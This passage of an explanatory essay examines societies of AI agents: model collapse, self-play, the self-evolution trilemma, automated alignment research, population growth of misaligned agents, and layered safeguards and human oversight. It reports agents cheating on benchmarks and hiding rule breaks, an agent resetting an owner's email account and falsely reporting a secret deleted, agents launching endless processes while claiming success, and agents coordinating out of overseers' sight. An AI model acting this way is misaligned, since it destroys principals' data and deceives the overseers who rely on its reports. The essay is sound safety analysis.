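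A lasting record isn't enough either, because Moltbook had one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares Moltbook with the agent incidents of 2026 and argues that Moltbook lacked a task worth coordinating around. This fits the Superminds Test, in which agents could solve the mathematics problems but had no reason to look for them. In July, by contrast, an agent with an impossible task had a strong reason to read what others had tried.

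Emergence World shows that memory, tools and opportunities to meet don't guarantee success. All five towns offered the same ones, yet two populations died out. The choice of model evidently matters too, as it did in the earlier experiment with shared memory.

The three conditions alone may not explain the July result. The July agents used some of OpenAI's most capable models, including one that was unusually persistent, while Moltbook had a mixture of models with instructions from thousands of owners. The July agents were also self-selected, because those that found the others were those that had looked for help. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same models a harmless problem and vary the goal, the memory and the means of communication one at a time.

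In all four cases, people supplied at least some of the conditions. Moltbook's creator built a forum with a permanent record but gave its members no common purpose. Emergence AI deliberately gave its towns memory, places to meet and a reason to stay alive. The wiki agents had a common goal because OpenAI had given many of them the same test, and a shared memory because people had built wikis for their own use.

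In July, OpenAI unintentionally created the conditions for a large number of agents to organise themselves. It gave them similar tasks, some of which it had mistakenly made impossible, and ran them at the same time with access to a shared system for obtaining software. The agents decided to cooperate, provided a coordinator and divided the work among themselves. Nobody designed the resulting organisation, but it depended on a goal that people had set.

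An open network of agents with different owners would not automatically have such a goal. Payment might give its members a reason to help one another, as the patchwork hypothesis assumes, but none of these four populations tested that at scale. None of them showed the breadth of a general intelligence either. The July agents all worked on versions of one problem in a field where their models were already strong.

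## Learning from one another without human data or judgement

When two agents in the maze experiment agreed on a coordinate system, the agreement lasted only as long as their conversation, so the next pair had to start again. Talking can improve a single result, but for ability to rise from one generation of agents to the next, an exchange has to have a lasting effect. It can change a model's weights (another word for its parameters), or it can be stored in a memory that later agents read, as the wiki pages were. Notes can pass on facts and methods, but unlike new weights, they can't make an agent better at understanding them.

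The boldest version of the claim relies on a closed loop, in which AI systems learn only from one another's output, with no human data, human judgement or outside check. Few real systems are fully closed, so it helps to ask which outside inputs each one needs.

### Training the members on the team's answers

In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) alternate between two steps. First, several models answer a set of questions together, for example by debating or by sending each question to the most suitable model. Then each model trains on the team's answers, a form of distillation. The improved models form a new team, and the cycle repeats up to three times. Across 15 sets of tasks, single models improved by 8.0% on average and teams by 14.9%.

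Some teams started with low scores. On ARC, a set of school science questions, three specialised models averaged 81.7% alone but only 68.9% when they debated. After the loop, the debating team scored 72.3% or 73.8%, depending on the training method, still below its members' initial solo average. In a group of general-purpose models, the top score on a mathematics test rose from 81.7% to 84.3%, so even the strongest model gained from a loop that included weaker partners.

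Models trained on the same answers may become more alike, and a team of similar models has less to gain from working together. Feng and colleagues therefore tried training each model on a mixture of the team's answers, the best member's answers and its own. This worked 4.67% better on average than training on the team's answers alone.

The models still depended on outside input. People wrote the questions, a separate reward model judged which answers were best when the team was learning routing, and the researchers used a set of test questions to choose which round's models to keep. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the gains would continue.

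### Model collapse

A loop that runs for much longer may make models worse, a problem known as model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), they trained each model entirely on the previous model's output for five to ten generations, and rare kinds of output disappeared.

Chance alone can make a rare style of answer disappear as models learn from one another. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is in an unusual style, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those answers. The chance that none of them is in that style is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies the frequencies it sees will never use the style, and neither will its successors. Even if the style survives this round, it can still vanish in a later one.

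Errors also build up. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analyse this in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In a simplified version of their setting, let s² be the average squared error of a model that learns from real data. If each model learns only from its predecessor, every round adds another s², so the error grows without limit. Now suppose that a share a of each round's data is fresh and real. The new model inherits only part of the old error:

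new error = (1 − a)² × old error + s²

The error then settles at s² / (1 − (1 − a)²), so fresh data stops it from growing forever. It is still about 5.3 times the error from using real data alone when 10% of the data is real, and about 1.3 times when 50% is.

The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that model collapse is inevitable without real data, but that adding real data to the training set in each generation can reduce it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data in this way cannot make models better from round to round. Even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from more data, though *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that training in two stages instead of mixing real and synthetic data avoids this.

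Wu and colleagues also examine groups of models that learn from one another, which is closer to a society of agents. A source that doesn't learn from anything, such as a store of natural data, is stable. Any learning model will collapse if it has no stable source to learn from, directly or through other models. Every model that learns from a collapsing one, even indirectly, will also collapse.

If three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns partly from one of them and partly from real data, all four collapse. The fourth collapses at any share of real data below 100%, because the errors it receives keep growing. Adding a single link can therefore make a previously stable network collapse.

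The result is also encouraging, because a model that has learned once from real data and then stops learning counts as stable, so other models can learn from its output indefinitely without collapsing. The proofs cover fairly simple statistical models, and avoiding collapse does not mean improving. But they suggest that a society of agents needs at least one fixed point of reference, and that its members must choose carefully whom they learn from. An open network has nobody to enforce this. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies for collapse assume someone controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has correct labels.

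### Self-play

Collapse is a danger when a system can't distinguish good output from bad. In self-play, a system generates its own practice material, and its results are scored by fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed people at board games this way in 2017, because the rules of a game determine who has won. Language models need a similar way to check results in other kinds of work.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, used a verifier, a program that can prove that a piece of code meets a specification for every possible input. Ordinary tests check only some inputs, so a model may learn to pass the tests with incorrect code. Each round of their method has four steps:

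1. A proposer, itself a language model, writes new specifications. It sees examples of earlier problems, labelled by how often the solver succeeded on them.
2. A solver tries each problem ten times.
3. The verifier accepts or rejects each solution.
4. The solver trains on accepted solutions, and its success rates become the labels for the next round.

The solver was a small model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often its first attempt was correct on two sets of problems it had not trained on.

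| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems only, with the verifier | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| New problems, with the verifier | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| New problems, without the verifier | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without the verifier, the new problems barely raised the solver's score on the first test and lowered it on the second. The solver improved over repeated rounds when the verifier was included. On a third set of problems, a solver given 1,000 new problems at once reached 21.0%, while one given them in five rounds of 200 reached 42.3%. Each improved solver helped to set more useful problems for the next.

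The original problems still came from human-written ones, and the model had already learned from human text and code. *Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having one model invent all its own tasks, which a program checks by running code. The resulting model outperformed others trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples, but it too began as a language model trained on human text.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two untrained networks and no training data. A generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and a learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time. The researchers considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but random noise would have earned that reward. They instead rewarded programs whose output pushed the learner further in the direction it had already been improving.

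The learner never trained on natural data, yet it became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music. After enough examples, it could also reverse a string of characters almost perfectly. The generator had produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas generating programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The researchers did use real text and DNA to choose some training settings. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so they are far from being useful assistants.

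Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of information. Universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, is common to many kinds of data, and a system can discover it by computation alone. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world, such as Paris being the capital of France, which the learner could not discover through any amount of self-play.

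Most tasks have no verifier. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports improvements on conversational tasks, but it uses a reward model as the judge and acknowledges that the quality of that model's judgements limits how much the system can improve. *G-Zero* (2026) replaces outside judges with a signal calculated from the model's own responses to hints and reports improvement on open-ended tasks. If such gains hold up, they show that a model can make better use of what it has already learned, but an internal signal can't supply facts the model never learned.

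### The self-evolution trilemma

What people value is also a fact about a particular world. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that this permanently limits closed societies of agents. Their "self-evolution trilemma" is the claim that no society of agents can continuously evolve itself, stay completely isolated from people, and remain as safe as it began, all at the same time.

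Their argument begins with the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let V stand for what people want, which the agents don't know exactly. Let S be the state of the whole society, including every model's weights and every stored memory. As in the discussion of synergy, I(V; S) is the information that S gives about V. One round of learning turns S into a new state, S′. There are two ways to add up what the old and new states together reveal about V:

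I(V; S, S′) = I(V; S) + I(V; S′ | S)

I(V; S, S′) = I(V; S′) + I(V; S | S′)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(V; S′ | S) is what the new state would add for someone who already knew the old one. In an isolated society this is zero, because the agents make S′ from nothing but S and chance. Setting the two lines equal then gives:

I(V; S′) = I(V; S) − I(V; S | S′)

The last term is the information lost in the round. It can't be negative, so I(V; S′) can't be greater than I(V; S).

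Suppose people prefer one of two policies, each equally likely beforehand to be the preferred one, and the society has a record of their preference that is right 90% of the time. That record contains about 0.53 bits of information about their preference, and the agents can't increase that amount by debating it, even for a thousand rounds. If a round of learning copies the record perfectly, no information is lost, but if the copy has a 10% chance of error, the new record is right 82% of the time and contains about 0.32 bits.

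The possibility of a perfect copy means the inequality doesn't prove that safety must decline. It rules out a gain in information, but it is compatible with no change at all. To get from there to a loss, Wang and colleagues add several assumptions:

- Each round uses a limited number of samples, so it may miss rare behaviour completely, as in the example of the unusual style.
- The agents train only on those samples, and not on any older data.
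- If neither a safe behaviour nor anything close to it appears in the samples, it becomes less likely in the next round. Wang and colleagues call this "locality of maintenance".
- Some kinds of safe behaviour have already become so rare that the samples often miss them.

These assumptions are plausible for many systems. A model that practises only mathematics, for instance, will see no examples of refusing to help with a crime, and may gradually stop refusing. But a designer could avoid them by keeping some of the original training data, or a frozen copy of the original model to check each new version. Neither would bring in new information from people, so the society would still be isolated under Wang and colleagues' definition. They themselves suggest periodically comparing agents with the original model and undoing changes that go too far. The theory shows that safety can erode in a closed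 society and gives a likely mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the three properties can never coexist.

The inequality also concerns what the society's state reveals about human values, while Wang and colleagues measure safety by how far the agents' output is from an ideal. The two can differ because a model may contain information about what people want and not act on it. Training could make such a model behave better or worse without adding or removing any of that information.

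The experiments used agents built on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in two closed systems. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries in a shared memory. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers tried to trick the agents into answering 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness with 817 questions.

In the system that changed the agents' weights, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system with shared memory also became easier to trick, but more slowly. The truthfulness of its answers declined faster, possibly because summaries of earlier conversations repeated and reinforced factual errors.

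A starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well on the original agents, so these societies were not very safe from the start. More importantly, Wang and colleagues report no comparison group that went through the same 20 rounds with outside feedback, so the decline could come from repeated training in general rather than from isolation. Their examples from Moltbook don't settle this either, because people influenced much of what the agents there wrote.

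### Why ability and values can part ways

The data-processing inequality applies to every subject, but it is consistent with the progress that Wilf and colleagues found because each verdict from the verifier gave the solver information about programming that its own guesses could not. Strictly speaking, a theorem's truth already follows from the axioms, so a reasoner with unlimited time would not need a checker. Real models have limited time, so a verdict gives them new information.

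A checker gives agents no new information about what people want. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that deletes every item satisfies it, because an empty list is never out of order, and a verifier would correctly accept that program. Someone has to know that people who sort a list want to keep its items. A society of agents could therefore become much better at proving theorems and writing code over many rounds while its information about human values stayed the same or declined.

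The strongest reply is that language models start with a lot of information about human values, because people have written so much about them. A more capable model might use that information better, and would probably work out that nobody wants an empty list. This may be enough for familiar situations, but it helps less where people disagree or change their minds, or where new technology creates choices that nobody has written about. A society of agents that grew more capable in isolation would probably face more and more of those choices.

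### AI research as a partly closed loop

Developers already use AI systems to help build the next generation. This makes AI research the most important real example of such a loop, although people still take part in it. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining this loop at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

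The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. It is 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

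Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress should be fastest, judging from self-play. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is a harder test because it depends on information about human values.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes, and posted its code and score for the others to build on.

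The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. For each of the seven faults these ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results.

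Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent's time cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person's, so the agents could be useful even if their average idea were worse.

People still made the choices in this loop that matter most for values. They chose the ten faults and the benchmarks that measured them, and the agents then searched for methods that scored well. The agents' success depended on the quality of those benchmarks, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The researchers also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid that they had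 broken a rule.

Many questions in alignment have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such questions, agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent intended to mislead. Adding agents might not help, because agents built on similar models may miss the same errors.

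## What becomes unsafe when people leave the loop

A person overseeing an automated process may set its goal, notice its errors, supply the values it should respect, stop it, and take responsibility for the result. People can give up some of these jobs and keep others. In Anthropic's automated alignment research, agents devised and tested the methods, but people still decided what counted as an improvement.

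Agents may keep pursuing a goal that makes no sense if nobody reviews it. In the July 2026 incident, a supervisor who noticed the impossible tasks could have withdrawn them.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind most Moltbook accounts, and could send email, store memories and run commands on their own virtual computers. Someone other than its owner asked one agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset the whole email account. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the data could still be recovered. A person might have caught the false report, and would probably have known that the owner's email mattered more than a stranger's secret. The self-evolution trilemma implies that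 agents cut off from people may not get better at such judgements.

Other agents in the study turned short requests into background processes with no end condition, reported success and moved on. Somebody had to notice those processes and stop them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an automatic kill switch works only if its designers foresee what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent a payment or published a document. Stopping a group of agents is harder still, because overseers need a record of every task one agent delegated to others. Without that record, the delegated work will continue after the first agent is stopped.

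### Who answers for the result

Shapira and colleagues ask who was to blame for the lost email account. It could be the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. They also list the agent itself, but an agent can't pay compensation. They don't settle the question, and note that psychology, philosophy and law would approach it differently.

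Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents are involved. Suppose a carrier's agent invents a delivery date, a supplier's agent passes it on, and a shop's agent promises it to customers. The carrier's agent introduced the error, but either of the others could have checked the date, and the customers dealt only with the shop. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands". They point to company law as a precedent, since courts can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee caused the harm.

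The precedent helps when a company runs the whole group, but an open network of agents may have no registered name or assets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an identity tied to a legal owner. That would show whose agents took part, but not how much each contributed to the harm. Insurance could compensate the customers before anyone had worked that out.

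### Why safe members don't guarantee a safe group

Some harms exist only in groups. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. An inspector who examined one of them might see only a program setting a profitable price. Similarly, the populations in Flint and colleagues' work settled on preferences that single agents didn't show.

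Agents can also pass problems to one another. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher got one agent to store a link to a "constitution" that outsiders could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence both.

A second opinion may add little if it relies on the same evidence. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on Discord, a chat service. Both agents correctly rejected the message. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. They then treated each other's agreement as confirmation.

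Communication between agents sometimes made them safer. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another complied. When they discussed the request, the agent that had refused warned that it looked like manipulation, and the other agreed to be more careful. So a group's safety depends partly on what its members tell one another, which testing each agent alone can't measure.

### How collaboration could create a critical population size

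The number of agents may matter too. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine when a population of misaligned agents, meaning agents with aims their developers did not intend, could keep growing. They assume only that gaining members, by whatever means, requires success at a difficult task, and that the population loses members as people shut agents down or the agents run out of resources.

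Let N be the number of agents and τ the average time one attempt takes. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the population disappears during each attempt. If every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, then on average:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. Its size makes no difference, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses. If the agents make one attempt together, their chance of success p(N) depends on how many there are:

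τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through branching choices. More agents can search further ahead, but every extra step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the benefit of adding agents gradually shrinks. If N₀ agents succeed with probability p₀, the result is:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

The collaboration gain β measures how much a larger group helps. Each doubling of the population multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

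Take the invented values κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and suppose ten agents succeed 10% of the time. Then p(N) = 1 − 0.9(N/10)^(−0.1), and the population grows when p(N) is above 0.2. p(N) equals 0.2 when (N/10)^0.1 = 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the critical size is 10 × 1.125^10, or about 32 agents.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain | Average loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
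| 32 | 19.9% | 6.4 | 6.4 | About 0 |
| 100 | 28.5% | 28.5 | 20.0 | +8.5 |
| 1,000 | 43.2% | 432 | 200 | +232 |

The individual agents are equally capable in every row. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in experiments in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A laboratory that tested only ten agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a larger population was safe. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, but the critical size is about 463.

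The critical size depends heavily on the other parameters. In the invented example, halving β raises it from 32 to about 105. Increasing losses from 20% to 30% per attempt raises it to about 123, so finding and stopping agents faster could help a lot. If losses were at least as large as the gains from a successful attempt (μ ≥ κ), no population could grow.

### How far to trust the model

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and state its assumptions:

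- Resources never run short, so κ stays the same however large the population becomes.
- The loss rate μ is also constant, although a larger population might be easier to detect.
- After a success, every existing agent can help add new ones, so gains are proportional to N.
- The mix of agents doesn't change, and the useful work they do together grows in proportion to their number.

The last assumption is doubtful, given how much coordination overhead reduced the performance of designed teams, so Crawley and Tanaka also try alternatives to it. If a communication bottleneck limits the total useful work, the critical size in their example rises from 463 to about 550, and with a smaller collaboration gain no population grows. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

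The equation also describes averages, while a joint attempt either succeeds or fails. With the invented numbers, a population of 50 is above the critical size, but it would still fail about 77% of the time and lose ten agents. The average is positive because a success would bring a net gain of 40. Staying below the critical size reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a population of ten has about a 1.5% chance of two successes in a row, which would bring it almost exactly to that size.

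There is little data for estimating the real numbers. Crawley and Tanaka found published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a set of computer-security tasks, and fitted values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of their example unchanged, those values give a critical size between about 88 and 1,780. The tasks also didn't test whether agents could add members to a population. The model shows that a critical size is possible, but not whether any existing population is near one.

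Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually enlarge agent populations in controlled environments and measure how success changes with size. Developers would estimate the critical size and keep deployed populations below it. They would repeat the tests for each new generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners.

This is sensible even if the equation is wrong, because the measurements would show whether larger groups were becoming more dangerous. But it works only if developers know how many agents are cooperating. In July, agents that were meant to work alone formed a group, and in an open network nobody controls the total number of agents.

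### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for networks of agents, because they expect no single measure to be enough.

The first layer is the design of the market in which agents trade services. The market would be separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with monitored channels between them. Before taking on risky work, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved harmfully. Fees would discourage actions that harm other agents more than the agent taking them. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay more, because the clutter makes searching harder for everyone. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or pause trading if, say, the number of transactions suddenly jumped.

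The second layer is baseline agent safety. To enter the market, each agent would have to resist manipulation, keep a record of its decisions, operate within its own restricted environment, and stop when an authorised overseer told it to.

The third layer is monitoring and oversight. Software would check for signs of danger, such as collusion or a sudden rise in the group's abilities. Trained people from independent organisations would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Some limits would be secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below them.

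The fourth layer, regulation, covers legal liability, insurance, safety standards, limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate, and agreements between countries.

If each of the four layers missed 10% of dangerous events and the layers failed independently, one event in 10,000 would get past all of them. But if every layer missed the same events, one in ten would get through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on the layers failing largely independently. That may be hard to achieve because several of their safeguards use AI systems to judge or monitor other AI systems, and all of these systems may share weaknesses.

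They also suggest that a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate messages between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internals. This advantage lasts only while agents communicate where overseers can see them, and the July agents found their own way to exchange messages.

Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so owners who use them could lose business to owners who skip them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. Isolating the market is also difficult, because agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so could also let them cause harm.

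### Who would run the safeguards

Most of these measures need an operator. A company can fill that role for its own agents, but patchwork AGI would probably involve many companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims. In the second, several organisations use a shared platform under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

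The table applies the four layers to these settings.

| Safeguard | One organisation | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | The organisation | The platform's operator, under agreed rules | Nobody by default |
| Baseline agent safety | The organisation | Each owner, with checks on entry | Each owner, if it chooses |
| Monitoring and oversight | The organisation | The operator sees exchanges, and owners see their own agents | Owners see only their own part |
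| Regulation | Usually one country's authorities | Possibly several countries' authorities | Many countries' authorities |

Reid and colleagues conclude that controls become harder for an organisation to apply in each successive setting. A company on a shared platform can disconnect its own agents, but it can't inspect or stop a competitor's. On the open internet, it may not know who owns the agents it deals with.

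A network that nobody planned is most likely to develop in the third setting, where the safeguards are weakest. Platforms could improve safety by admitting only identified and insured agents, provided that businesses preferred to trade on those platforms. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that governments could license private auditors and insurers to compete in checking agents. However, whoever ran the central infrastructure would have a great deal of power. The researchers warn that a company, or the network of agents itself, might take control of that infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them against others.

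### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

One way to avoid these problems is to keep people in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Their scale of autonomy starts with a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which path the program follows, how to use a tool, and which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, at the top of the scale, can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

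They base their case on a review of AI products and earlier research. Greater autonomy has benefits, such as more help for people with disabilities, but it also lets errors accumulate and makes safety, privacy and security harder to protect. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

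The example supports human checks, but the people needed independent information to check the alarm against. A person who saw only the faulty display might have believed it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even AGI should remain under some human control. They are responding to the arguments that fully autonomous AI could make up for human error, or that AGI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Their position therefore doesn't rule out highly capable AI, or agents that work for days without asking for help.

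What it does rule out is less clear. Their table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. Their written definition covers only agents that can go beyond limits set in advance, which is more useful but harder to apply to a group. If one agent may write code but not run it, and another may run code but not write it, the two together might be fully autonomous even though neither is alone.

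### Agents that check other agents

Some researchers would rather build rules and checks into the system than rely on people outside it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that central oversight and periodic audits become less effective when models negotiate and coordinate with each other, because these methods assume a stable system that outsiders can observe. It proposes an "institutional" approach, in which a network continually enforces and revises its own rules.

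*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) describes how to write such a rule. The rule must specify whom it covers, which action it requires, permits or forbids, when it applies, and what happens to violators. For example, a purchasing agent must not spend more than $500 without approval, or it loses access to its account. The aim is to make obeying the rules each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

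Enforcing rules on AI agents may have to depend more on punishment than it does with people. *Institutional AI* (2026) observes that people also follow rules because of moral commitments, emotions and concern for their reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalents. If breaking a rule gains an agent 10 units of money and monitors catch one violation in five, the penalty must be more than 50 units for cheating to lose money on average. An owner who can delete an agent and start another under a new name may never pay, which is a good reason to require a deposit in advance.

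Agents that check other agents must also be good at their job. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. A later version, with improved models and tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better at Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An AI manager evidently doesn't guarantee sound decisions, although the experiment doesn't show how the shop would have done without one.

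*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a more systematic test, in which similar populations of agents would work under different institutions. It suggests MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents, as one setting. Such experiments are needed because the simulated towns described earlier had laws but no effective enforcement, so they show little about whether institutions can control agents.

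The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Törnberg wants institutions to remain accountable to legitimate human purposes, which leaves people to decide what those purposes are. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to refuse particular actions. An institution could allow both if people set the rules and approved the few irreversible actions, while agents checked routine work. Whether that would keep people in control depends on how well they can supervise agents.

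### How well people supervise agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested how well people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

In the first study, participants could watch the agent, change its plan and read a record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. Participants found the records long and repetitive.

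The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

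In the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new display and compared it with the original. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when participants correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
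| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but the improvement in accuracy was too small to be meaningful. People who missed an error were also more confident that they were right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that describing and summarising an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

The studies were small, and researchers prepared the new displays by hand. Some participants also found the new display hard to learn, so practice might improve their results. But they knew their job was to look for errors, and several said they would check less carefully in everyday life. These results support the worry that human approval can become a formality, even when reviewers try to do it well.

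Speed is a bigger problem with large groups of agents. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. If checking a message took as long as checking one answer with the new display, keeping up would have required nearly 1,900 people working without a break. Many messages would take less time, but reading them all would still be impractical. Tomašev and colleagues add that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

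People could read a random sample instead. If they read 1% of messages, they would have more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that appeared in 500 messages, though they might not recognise it. They would miss a single decisive message 99% of the time. Sampling is therefore better for finding common behaviours than rare catastrophes. To guard against those catastrophes, people would need to approve certain actions in advance.

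Gardhouse and colleagues note that close supervision reduces the main benefit of agents, which is that they can work without it. A business may therefore be tempted to keep a reviewer for appearance's sake but give that person too little time to do the job.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These requirements are not yet in force and will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

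Even then, many agents may fall outside the duty. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and uses in areas such as education, employment and justice. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would also include general-purpose systems unless their providers clearly exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer would not be enough if such uses were foreseeable.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. A provider has to build in oversight measures or tell the organisation using the system which ones to carry out. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, that organisation must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if serious risks appear. But the Act does not clearly require it to carry out all the measures the provider recommends. Article 14 also assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour and halt it safely, which may not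 be true of fast-moving agents.

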